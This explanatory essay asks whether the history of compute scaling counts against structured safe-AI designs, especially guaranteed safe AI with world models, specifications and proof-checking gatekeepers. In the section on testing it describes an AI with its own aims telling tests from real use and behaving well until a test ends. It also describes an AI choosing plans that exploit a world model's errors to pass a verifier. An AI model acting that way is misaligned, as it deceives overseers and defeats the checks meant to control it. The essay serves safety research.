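# Does the history of compute scaling count against structured and provably safe AI?

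## The record of compute and general methods, and the designs it is turned against

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use more computation have in the long run beaten methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, named it in a short essay in March 2019. Some critics have since used it to argue against proposals for safe AI that rely on structured design, in which people choose a system's parts and the connections between them so that they can limit, inspect or prove what the system does. The critics expect such systems to fall behind, as hand-built chess and speech programs did.

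### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern of four steps. Researchers build knowledge of a problem into their programs. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. Later the programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search (trying many possibilities, such as moves in a game) and learning (adjusting a program from data or experience). The lesson is bitter because the approach that wins is rarely the one the researchers favoured.

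Sutton's reason is the falling cost of computation. The computation available hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that symbolic methods, in which people write out explicit rules and logic, were central to the field for so long because scarce computation forced people to simplify. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he argues that they tend to in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

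Computation is still getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew very little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The total supply of computing power is growing faster than this because buyers are also spending more. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib revisits Sutton's essay and concludes that scalable methods show their advantage only once someone has paid for the hardware.

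### The cases

Sutton's first example is the IBM chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 through massive, deep search on special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Deep Blue also relied on chess experts' knowledge, and Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, seems right to call it a hybrid. He points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that the machine examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One of these, a rule about the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture, was critical in the second game of the match.

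The cleaner case in chess came twenty years later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of the game. Starting from random play, AlphaZero played against itself and used those games to train a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate the final result from any position. A general search procedure used both. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program with features handcrafted by experts, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It looked at 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish looked at 70 million, so brute force during play does not explain the result. DeepMind had put the computation into training, using 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games.

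According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics (rules of thumb for judging a position), so programs had to learn that knowledge themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned at first from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. AlphaGo Zero still used one human insight, that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value of a Go position. AlphaZero did without it and won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

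In speech recognition, separate expert modules gave way to single models, but the analysis of speech behind the modules lasted for decades. In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell advised the field to use many more sources of knowledge, on six levels from acoustics to meaning. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, whose authors include Raj Reddy and James Baker, who built systems in that period, contrasts two responses. The Hearsay system had many semi-independent modules, each with its own expertise, that communicated to reach an answer. Dragon and Harpy each used a single, fairly simple model and searched for the best overall match. Dragon's was a hidden Markov model, which treats the sounds as the observable output of a hidden sequence of states and learns the probabilities from recordings. Harpy won a contest set by the US defence research agency DARPA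 to recognise 1,000 words by 1976, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Later systems kept Newell's six levels, representing each as a layer inside one large statistical model.

The turning point in computer vision came in 2012, in an annual contest that had begun two years earlier. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and the contest counted an error whenever the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. The 2012 winner, a neural network from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The runner-up converted each picture into features that people had designed, then passed these to a simple classifier. The Toronto network was trained end to end, meaning that it learned every step from the raw colour values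 to the label. A year later the vast majority of entrants used networks of the same kind, and by 2015 the winning error had fallen to 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained human.

Even that network had some design built in, because it used convolution, which applies the same small detector at every place in an image and so assumes that an object looks alike wherever it appears. In 2019 Sutton named convolution as one of the few ideas of this kind that modern vision systems retained. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a transformer, a general architecture from language processing. The transformer processed each image as a sequence of square patches and had to learn almost all the spatial relations between them. With 1.3 million training images, it scored a few percentage points below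 convolutional networks of similar size. With 300 million, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on the same test, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and needed about a quarter of the computation to train. The crossover point, at which the less structured system overtakes the more structured one on a given task, lies somewhere between those two amounts of data. Someone who ran only the smaller experiment would have concluded that the built-in assumption was worth keeping.

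Since Sutton wrote, language processing has also moved to general methods that rely on compute. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) observes that today's language models use none of the grammatical parsers or logical forms that dominated the field in the late twentieth century.

### How far the claim reaches

All of this concerns capability. Sutton compares methods by games won, words recognised and images classified. He doesn't discuss safety or whether people can predict or control what a program will do.

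Sutton names two general methods, search and learning, and treats them as equals. He does not say that larger neural networks are all anyone needs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to a misinterpretation of his essay, whether by Sutton or by readers, and argues that scale is necessary but insufficient. A program that generates millions of candidate answers and tests each one against a fixed rule uses computation the way Sutton recommends. AlphaZero combined search and learning, and throughout its training the exact, human-written rules of chess determined which moves were legal and who had won.

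Sutton's advice goes beyond his historical examples. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only the methods by which a program can discover such things. The evidence for this advice is more mixed. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in lattice field theory, a way of computing the behaviour of subatomic particles, that are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would fit the cases above fairly well, since physicists can state the symmetries of a theory exactly but nobody can write down exactly what makes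 a photograph a photograph of a dog.

Nielsen also objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He adds that nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. Programmers now have AI write much of their code, and *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) describes people who have it write 70 to 80% of theirs. But the AI still produces ordinary programs, which people can read and test.

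Specialised systems are also compatible with the essay. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes knowledge of a domain from focus on it. It argues that as computation grows, engineers need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system still gains from working on proteins alone. AlphaZero also fits this description, since DeepMind used one algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

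Sutton does not think today's language models fulfil his argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he rejected the view that imitating people gives a model a good starting point for later learning from experience. In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Critics who cite his bitter lesson in favour of scaling up such models are claiming more than he believes.

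### Terms and proposals

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes. AlphaZero is an agent when it plays, because it picks moves in order to win. Its network's estimate of who will win is, by itself, just a prediction, and a program that only printed that estimate would not be an agent.

A scaffold is ordinary code that calls a model, gives it tools and controls what happens to its outputs. A simple scaffold for programming might send a model a bug report, run the tests on the repair it returns, send back any errors, and install the repair only when every test passes. Zmiev extends Sutton's argument to scaffolds, and holds that each new model makes the workflows people built around the last one useless.

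Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case that the model of the system covers. For example, engineers could run a traffic-light controller for a month without seeing a failure and still not know what it would do in some rare combination of signals. A proof could show that no combination ever turns both directions green at once. However, the proof would not cover a faulty bulb if the mathematical description of the crossing left bulbs out.

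Such proofs can be far too long for anyone to read, so people use a proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Suppose an AI produces a ten-thousand-line proof about the traffic lights. The engineers do not need to trust the AI or follow its reasoning, because the checker rejects the proof if even one line does not follow from the lines before it.

Four proposals draw on these ideas. One is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It would pair a powerful AI with a world model (a description of how actions lead to consequences) and a safety specification (a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable). Using the world model, a verifier would then have to prove that the AI meets the specification, or at least put an upper bound on the probability of harm.

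In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. The proposal describes a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or checking a design. People would combine services for larger jobs, and no one system would need broad goals of its own.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. It could help with research, and it could also estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

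Modular designs still produce an agent but divide its work among separate parts, such as one that predicts, one that plans and one that judges the plans. Designers could then read what passes between the parts, and test or restrict each part on its own.

In all four designs, safety is meant to come from how people put the system together, whereas developers usually train one large network and hope to instil good behaviour in it. All four can include learned parts, and none requires programmers to write out by hand what the system knows about the world. Guaranteed safe AI does, however, require someone or something to state that knowledge precisely enough for a proof.

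## The case that structured safe designs will fall behind

Critics use the bitter lesson to make three separate arguments against these designs, and any one could be right even if the other two are wrong. The capability argument is that designed structure stops yielding gains while end-to-end training keeps improving. The competition argument is that a structured system may work well but lose to an opaque system that someone finishes sooner, so it never governs the systems that matter. The relocation argument is that a structure can judge a capable AI only if part of it is about as intelligent as that AI, and only opaque learning produces such a part. The designers would then have moved the safety problem into the safeguard without solving it.

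### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the capability version runs as follows.

1. Developers will go on getting more computation and more data.
2. End-to-end training turns extra computation and data into capability at a higher rate than structured designs do.
3. For any given task, therefore, there is a crossover point beyond which the end-to-end system does better.
4. Developers will be past that point on the tasks where a failure would be catastrophic.

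The competition version adds two claims about how developers behave and what a safe design can protect against.

5. Developers will use whichever system is most capable or is ready first, and no law or agreement will stop them.
6. A safe design protects people only from the systems that someone builds to that design.

The relocation version has its own premises.

7. To limit a capable AI, a safeguard has to judge whether the AI's actions are acceptable.
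8. Judging those actions takes roughly as much intelligence as coming up with them.
9. Only learning on a large scale produces that much intelligence, and people cannot read what such learning produces.

A careful developer with no rivals would still face the relocation problem. The competition version does not require structured designs to plateau, because a one-year delay would be enough if an opaque system changed the world during that year.

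### Who holds which version

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI smarter than people, stated the main idea of the capability version in 2023. He wrote that those at the forefront of the field had taken the bitter lesson to heart. He thinks the lesson suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably remain one that "doesn't shed much light on how those systems work", though he doesn't take it to mean that there is nothing to learn about how AI minds solve problems. He describes modern AI engineering as training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, with little ambition left to understand minds.

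Soares regrets this, because he thinks the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are dim without a science of artificial minds. If researchers could see in detail how a language model reaches its outputs, he expects that they would find a tangle of coincidences and hacks, and that untangling it would make the AI more capable as well as easier to aim. On his account, then, a legible system could beat an illegible one, but it would arrive later. He also expects that whenever people work out how to aim an AI better, someone nearby will take the insights that make AI more powerful and use them, which brings him close to the competition version.

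Ethan Mollick, who writes about how organisations use AI, applies the capability version to office work. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* quotes his suggestion that an organisation able to define quality and supply enough examples might train AI agents on outputs alone, and get similar results whether or not it understands its own processes. A company's careful map of its workflow has much the same role in his argument as designed structure has in the argument about safety.

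OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), comes closest to the relocation version in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He grants that developers use a variety of methods, but describes these as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He is describing how AI works today and isn't criticising any safety proposal. A critic would have to add that a world model or a gatekeeper would also just harness the same opaque intelligence.

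Suppose an AI proposes a new way to run a city's water supply. Ordinary code can check that the plan never sets the chlorine dose above a fixed limit. But to check that the plan will harm nobody, a safeguard has to predict how it will affect the pipes, the pumps and the people who drink the water. If only a large trained network can make that prediction, the designers have to trust that network, even though they built the safeguard because they didn't trust such networks.

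### The crossover model

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a more careful form of the capability version in a comment on Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained to play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, among other tasks. Quoting his own earlier comment on comprehensive AI services, he wrote that an end-to-end system outperforms a structured one at some level of data, model capacity and computation, but that the structured system will typically do better below that level. He added that the level varies by task and is higher for harder tasks. Shah called this claim related to the bitter lesson but not the same, and he limited it to the training distribution, meaning situations like those in the training data.

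An invented example shows how the model works. Let C be the amount of computation in arbitrary units, and let scores have no upper limit. On an easier task, the structured system scores 60 + 5·log10(C) points and the end-to-end system scores 20 + 15·log10(C). The structured system leads by 40 points at C = 1. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 5 points to its score and 15 to the end-to-end system's. The lead therefore shrinks by 10 points each time and disappears at C = 10^4.

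On a harder task, the structured system might score 40 + 5·log10(C) and the end-to-end system −20 + 15·log10(C). Both scores are lower than before, but the end-to-end system's score drops more because it still has to learn some of what designers built into the structured system. The structured system now leads by 60 points at C = 1, and the end-to-end system needs six tenfold increases in compute to catch up.

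| Computation (C) | Easier task, structured | Easier task, end-to-end | Harder task, structured | Harder task, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 10^4 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 10^5 | 85 | 95 | 65 | 55 |
| 10^6 | 90 | 110 | 70 | 70 |

The crossover on the harder task therefore takes 100 times as much computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, the two crossovers are log(100)/log(4), or about 3.3, years apart. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that You estimates for sales of computing power, they would be about five years apart.

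Shah's conclusion favours the critics less than one might expect. He assumes that data, model capacity and computation will all grow, and he expects structured systems to perform the most complex tasks AI can do at any given time. He expects end-to-end systems to take over those tasks later, but by then people will have found harder tasks for structured systems.

Which kind of system becomes dangerous first depends on how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on the harder task. The structured system reaches it at C = 10^4 and the end-to-end system at about 10^5.3, which is 2.2 years later if compute grows fourfold a year. If the threshold is 80 points, the end-to-end system reaches it first by the same margin. Shah seems to expect AI to be fairly general by the time it is dangerous. He thinks that when AI is first competent enough to wrest control from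 humanity, there will plausibly also be household robots that see, hear and flexibly do what people tell them. Gato did not impress him much, since merging many tasks into one network shows little if the result is worse at most of them and no better at anything new.

The timing of the crossover is very sensitive to the slopes. If a tenfold increase in computation added 10 points instead of 15 to the end-to-end system's score on the harder task, the crossover would move from 10^6 to 10^12, which is about ten years later if computation grows fourfold a year. If the structured system improved with computation as fast as its rival, the lines would never cross. All four safety designs can include learned parts, so their defenders can hope for improvement close to that rate. A critic would answer that the hand-designed connections between the parts will hold the whole system back, much as hand-designed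 features held back image recognition before 2012. The capability version depends mostly on who is right.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI has recently published data on whether pretraining is still improving. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, before developers train it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over every token (a word or piece of a word).

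*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the right next token a probability of about 37%, compared with about 47% at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

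Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

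The speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The same report notes that two broad indices of model capability show no matching break in 2026, and that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, but less clearly. To explain this mismatch, METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely moves. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

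None of these doubts concerns the direction of the trend, and Raschka seems right that pretraining has not hit a plateau. It is less clear how much of the progress came from computation, which is the subject of Sutton's argument. Raschka wants to see the same chart plotted against the computation used in training. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said people tend to overestimate how much computation its models need. According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he put most of the Claude models released in 2026 at under 10^26 operations each, often far under, including some that advanced the frontier.

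In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's jump. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all that research together and use computing power it had not yet been able to exploit. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, human ideas contributed much of the jump. But those ideas were about how to train a predictor, whereas Sutton warns against building in knowledge of particular problems.

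The loss also doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement from their successes and failures. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later training and from the shift to models that reason at length. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. This doesn't help the case for structured designs, because reinforcement learning is as general a method as pretraining.

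OpenAI's chart contains no structured system, though. It is evidence that one line is still rising, but it can't show where that line would cross a structured system's.

The protein results that OpenAI published two days later do allow a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese report, says that 35 of 322 designs bound (10.9%), with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%.

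GPT-6.2 did well on the more limited job of redesigning the parts of small antibodies that grip their targets. Of 182 new sequences, 128 (70%) bound. In a computer test of building proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but a newer internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

General models have gone from slightly behind the specialised one to well ahead on the computer test, so a critic can fairly say that a crossover is under way. The laboratory figures are harder to compare because they come from different experiments. RFdiffusion is also a neural network trained on protein data, so this compares broad training with narrow training, and a win for broad training would not show that structure is a handicap. The process that produced the 35 successes was structured, with a general model designing the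 shapes and specialised models filling in the sequences and screening the results. That fits Shah's view that structured systems do the hardest tasks first.

### What the record can support

Of the three versions, only the capability version rests mainly on the record, and even that version requires forecasting from past cases. Sutton picked chess, Go, speech and vision when he already knew how each had turned out. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* observes that in these fields success is easy to define, such as winning a game, and the problem is easy to represent as data. Most organisations, by contrast, struggle to state firm goals, and people game the measures that managers choose.

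Safety is more like the organisation than the chess game, because nobody has a score for "harmed no one" that a program could not game. This is a serious problem for any design that requires a precise safety specification. It is also a problem for anyone who expects end-to-end training to overtake structured designs on safety, because training needs a target too. Training can at least use examples and people's ratings instead of the exact statement that a proof needs.

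Illustrative arithmetic shows how much the choice of cases matters. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to forecast from a short run of results, puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Four wins in four fields give 5/6, or 83%. If those four were the only wins among ten comparable fields, the estimate would be 5/12, or 42%. Sutton did not count the fields in which built-in knowledge held up, and there seem to be some, such as lattice field theory. The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but Sutton's four cases amount to fewer than four independent tests, because all four relied on the same cheaper hardware and several on neural networks.

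*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* describes how Stockfish overtook Leela, a program that had learned chess by playing itself on an enormous scale. After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the Stockfish team borrowed Leela's deep-learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, and put it inside their existing search program. The result runs on a phone. The essay treats this as a counterexample to the bitter lesson, but that is only partly right. The team replaced human judgement of positions with learned judgement, as Sutton would have advised, and kept a fast search, which he also favours. Still, Stockfish's kind of design survived AlphaZero's victory by adding a learned part, and the safety designs could do the same.

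Critics who apply the history of compute scaling to safety must also assume that limits and checks handicap a system in the same way as built-in knowledge of a problem. Defenders of proof-based designs reject that assumption.

The competition version of the argument depends on premises about markets and governments, which chess results can't support. There is some other evidence for them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, probably because the company was using AI to automate research. METR thought the increase could be anywhere from 30% to a tripling. If opaque systems help to build their successors, a structured rival that starts a year behind may fall further behind each year.

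However, leading developers are now discussing limits in public. Pachocki has proposed that they commit to common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published his company's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures.

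The proposal is not a commitment, and it has practical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so comparing that loss directly would make them look closer to any limit. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Kahn writes that nobody has worked out how to reach or enforce an agreement to slow down. The premise that rivals will not hold back is therefore plausible, but it is a political forecast and needs its own evidence.

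The competition version of the argument also requires an estimate of the handicap's size. Without one, it counts against every safety measure that slows a developer down at all, including the testing that developers already pay for. According to the crossover model, the handicap can even be negative, because the structured system is the better product on tasks too hard for end-to-end systems at the current level of computation. A developer who cared only about beating rivals would choose the structured system for those tasks.

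The record gives the least support to the relocation version, because judging doesn't always take as much intelligence as acting. However strong AlphaZero became, the rules of chess could still settle who had won, and it doesn't take a grandmaster to recognise checkmate. But AlphaZero could not use those rules alone to judge whether a move in the middle of a game was good. It needed its trained network, which no one could read. A rule that chlorine must stay below a limit can be checked directly, like checkmate, while checking a rule that nobody may come to harm is more like judging a move in the middle of the game. The history of computation does not show how much of safety people can turn into rules of that first kind.

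## Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over its world model

Guaranteed safe AI is the most vulnerable of the four designs to the relocation argument, because it depends on a component that predicts what an AI's actions will do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The seventeen authors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bengio. They describe a family of approaches, each with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

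### How the parts work together

The guarantee has a simple form. Let M be the world model, π the AI's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) and ε the largest acceptable probability of harm, where harm means any outcome that the specification forbids. The verifier has to establish that

P_M(harm | π) ≤ ε

The subscript M means that this probability is calculated within the world model. Whether the limit also holds in the real world depends on how good M is, and most of the dispute is about that.

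The AI in the earlier example proposes a new way to run a city's water supply. Engineers write, or have an AI write, a description of how the pumps, valves and dosing equipment affect pressure and chlorine throughout the water system, including how often a pump fails. They also specify acceptable outcomes, such as chlorine staying between two limits at every tap. The AI, which may be as opaque as any other large neural network, then produces a control plan and a proof that the plan meets these requirements. A proof checker checks the proof, and a gatekeeper passes the plan to the pumps only if the proof is valid.

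The verifier can also keep running after the plan starts. A monitor compares what happens in the pipes with what the world model predicted, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two diverge. This protects against some of the engineers' errors in the model, provided that the divergence appears before any damage occurs.

People don't have to trust the AI that found the plan, but they do have to trust the world model, the specification and the checker. They can inspect all three if they have built them to be inspectable. The paper also argues that this has a political advantage, since two parties who distrust each other could agree on a specification and each check the same certificate.

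However, the gatekeeper blocks any plan that nobody can prove safe, including many safe ones. David Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, thinks the approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI system that does nothing. If the model of the water network were too vague, nobody could prove that any plan would avoid poisoning people, so the pumps would never receive an instruction.

### Why the framework asks for more than tests

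Developers can test an AI in only a small sample of the situations it will meet, and it may behave differently in the rest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that some people will deliberately look for inputs that make a system misbehave, and may be better at finding them than the testers were. An AI with aims of its own could also tell a test from real use, and behave well until the test is over.

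Even without an adversary, ruling out rare failures by testing takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. The result applies only to situations like those in the trials. If a failure could kill thousands of people, testers can run the trials only in a simulation, which is itself a kind of world model.

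Robert Worden, a researcher at the Active Inference Institute in California, illustrates the problem in *AI and World Models* (2026) with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but this shows only that 120 entries are correct. People trust a pocket calculator after far fewer tests because they have a theory of how it works, from which they can prove that it multiplies any two numbers correctly. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, because the only complete theory of it is a list of billions of connection weights.

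Worden goes too far in concluding that nobody can extrapolate with confidence from a network's test results. The vision networks that won the 2012 contest and later ones classified photographs they had never seen, at error rates that people could predict fairly well from earlier tests. But those error rates were averages, so they didn't show which photographs a network would get wrong, or whether an attacker could find one that it would get wrong every time, and safety often depends on these specific failures.

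### Degrees of formality

The framework does not require every part to be a piece of formal mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. There are six levels for the world model:

- At level 0 there is no explicit world model, and the assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can read.
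- At level 2, a learned system generates causal models with probabilities attached. People test it by seeing whether it takes established scientific models seriously enough.
- At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full, though machine learning may have helped to write them.
- Level 4 requires a proof that the models are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- At level 5 the guarantee no longer depends on one particular model, because it has to hold in every possible world.

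The eight levels for the specification range from no specification to a complete statement of everything people might want in any situation. In between are specifications that a system learns from human judgements and others that people write with increasing precision. The eleven levels for the verifier start with no quantitative guarantee, continue through various kinds of testing and then methods whose estimates approach the truth as computation grows, and end with formal proof.

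A system at the bottom of these scales is ordinary machine learning. A level 1 simulator improves with data and computation like any other trained network, so Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect it to fall behind. But its guarantee is only as trustworthy as a network that nobody understands. The guarantee means more at higher levels, where people or their AI assistants have to do more of the work that Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson." The capability argument is therefore stronger at higher levels, and a critic who assumes that programmers will write the whole model by hand is criticizing only the upper levels.

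Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim the year before in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which calls mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose that every powerful AI should carry a proof that it meets its requirements, and that chips should be built not to run any program without one. If terrorists then tried to use AI to release a virus, they would need a design program, a data centre, a DNA synthesis machine and a fleet of drones, none of which would work without a proof of safety.

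Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal goes beyond the 2024 framework in two ways. They want AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents a bioweapon, whereas the 2024 framework also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. They also need all the world's hardware to enforce the rule, while a single water company could adopt a gatekeeper by itself. They acknowledge that turning everything an AI has learned into readable code may take an AI about as capable as a person, and that by then it may be too late to start.

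### What a proof is worth when the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan for the water network causes harm with probability at most 0.0001, according to the world model. Suppose too that the model's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.01 in total variation. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between them on any single event. Harm is one such event, so its real probability is at most

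0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101

The engineers have proved a limit of one in 10,000 but can rely on only about one in 99. They would gain much more from a better model than from a better proof, which would hardly help.

| Limit proved inside the model | Possible error of the model | Limit in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.010001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

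This gets worse as the AI submits more plans. If it submits 100 plans and each has the limits in the table's top row, the chance that at least one causes harm is at most the sum of their limits. That sum is 0.01 inside the model but 1.01 in the world, where it sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

The calculation also assumes that the error stays below 0.01 for whichever plan the AI chooses. A low average error over all plans would give much less protection. If the model wrongly rates one harmful plan in every 10,000 as safe, a person who picks plans at random will rarely pick one of these. An AI that compares a million plans will find about 100, and it may prefer them if they look better than other plans only because the model has missed their drawbacks.

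Only errors about harm matter, so a model can be badly wrong about electricity prices without weakening a guarantee about chlorine. Designers can also make the model deliberately cautious. Dalrymple favours infra-Bayesianism, in which the model holds a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by the worst of them. If the engineers know only that a pump fails between 0.1% and 2% of the time, the proof has to work at every rate in that range. The limit then carries over to the world unchanged, as long as the set contains the true distribution. A wider set is more likely to contain it, but also makes the gatekeeper block more plans.

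### Whether the world model must be as intelligent as the AI

A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised its proposed world model. The commenter understood Dalrymple's plan to be for people to build a readable model by hand that predicts the world about as well as the AI does. The commenter thought this was very unlikely to work, even with vast amounts of AI labour, but perhaps worth exploring as a long shot. With less confidence, the commenter also doubted that anyone could prove much about such a model, since a detailed simulation may take too much compute to run on more than a few inputs.

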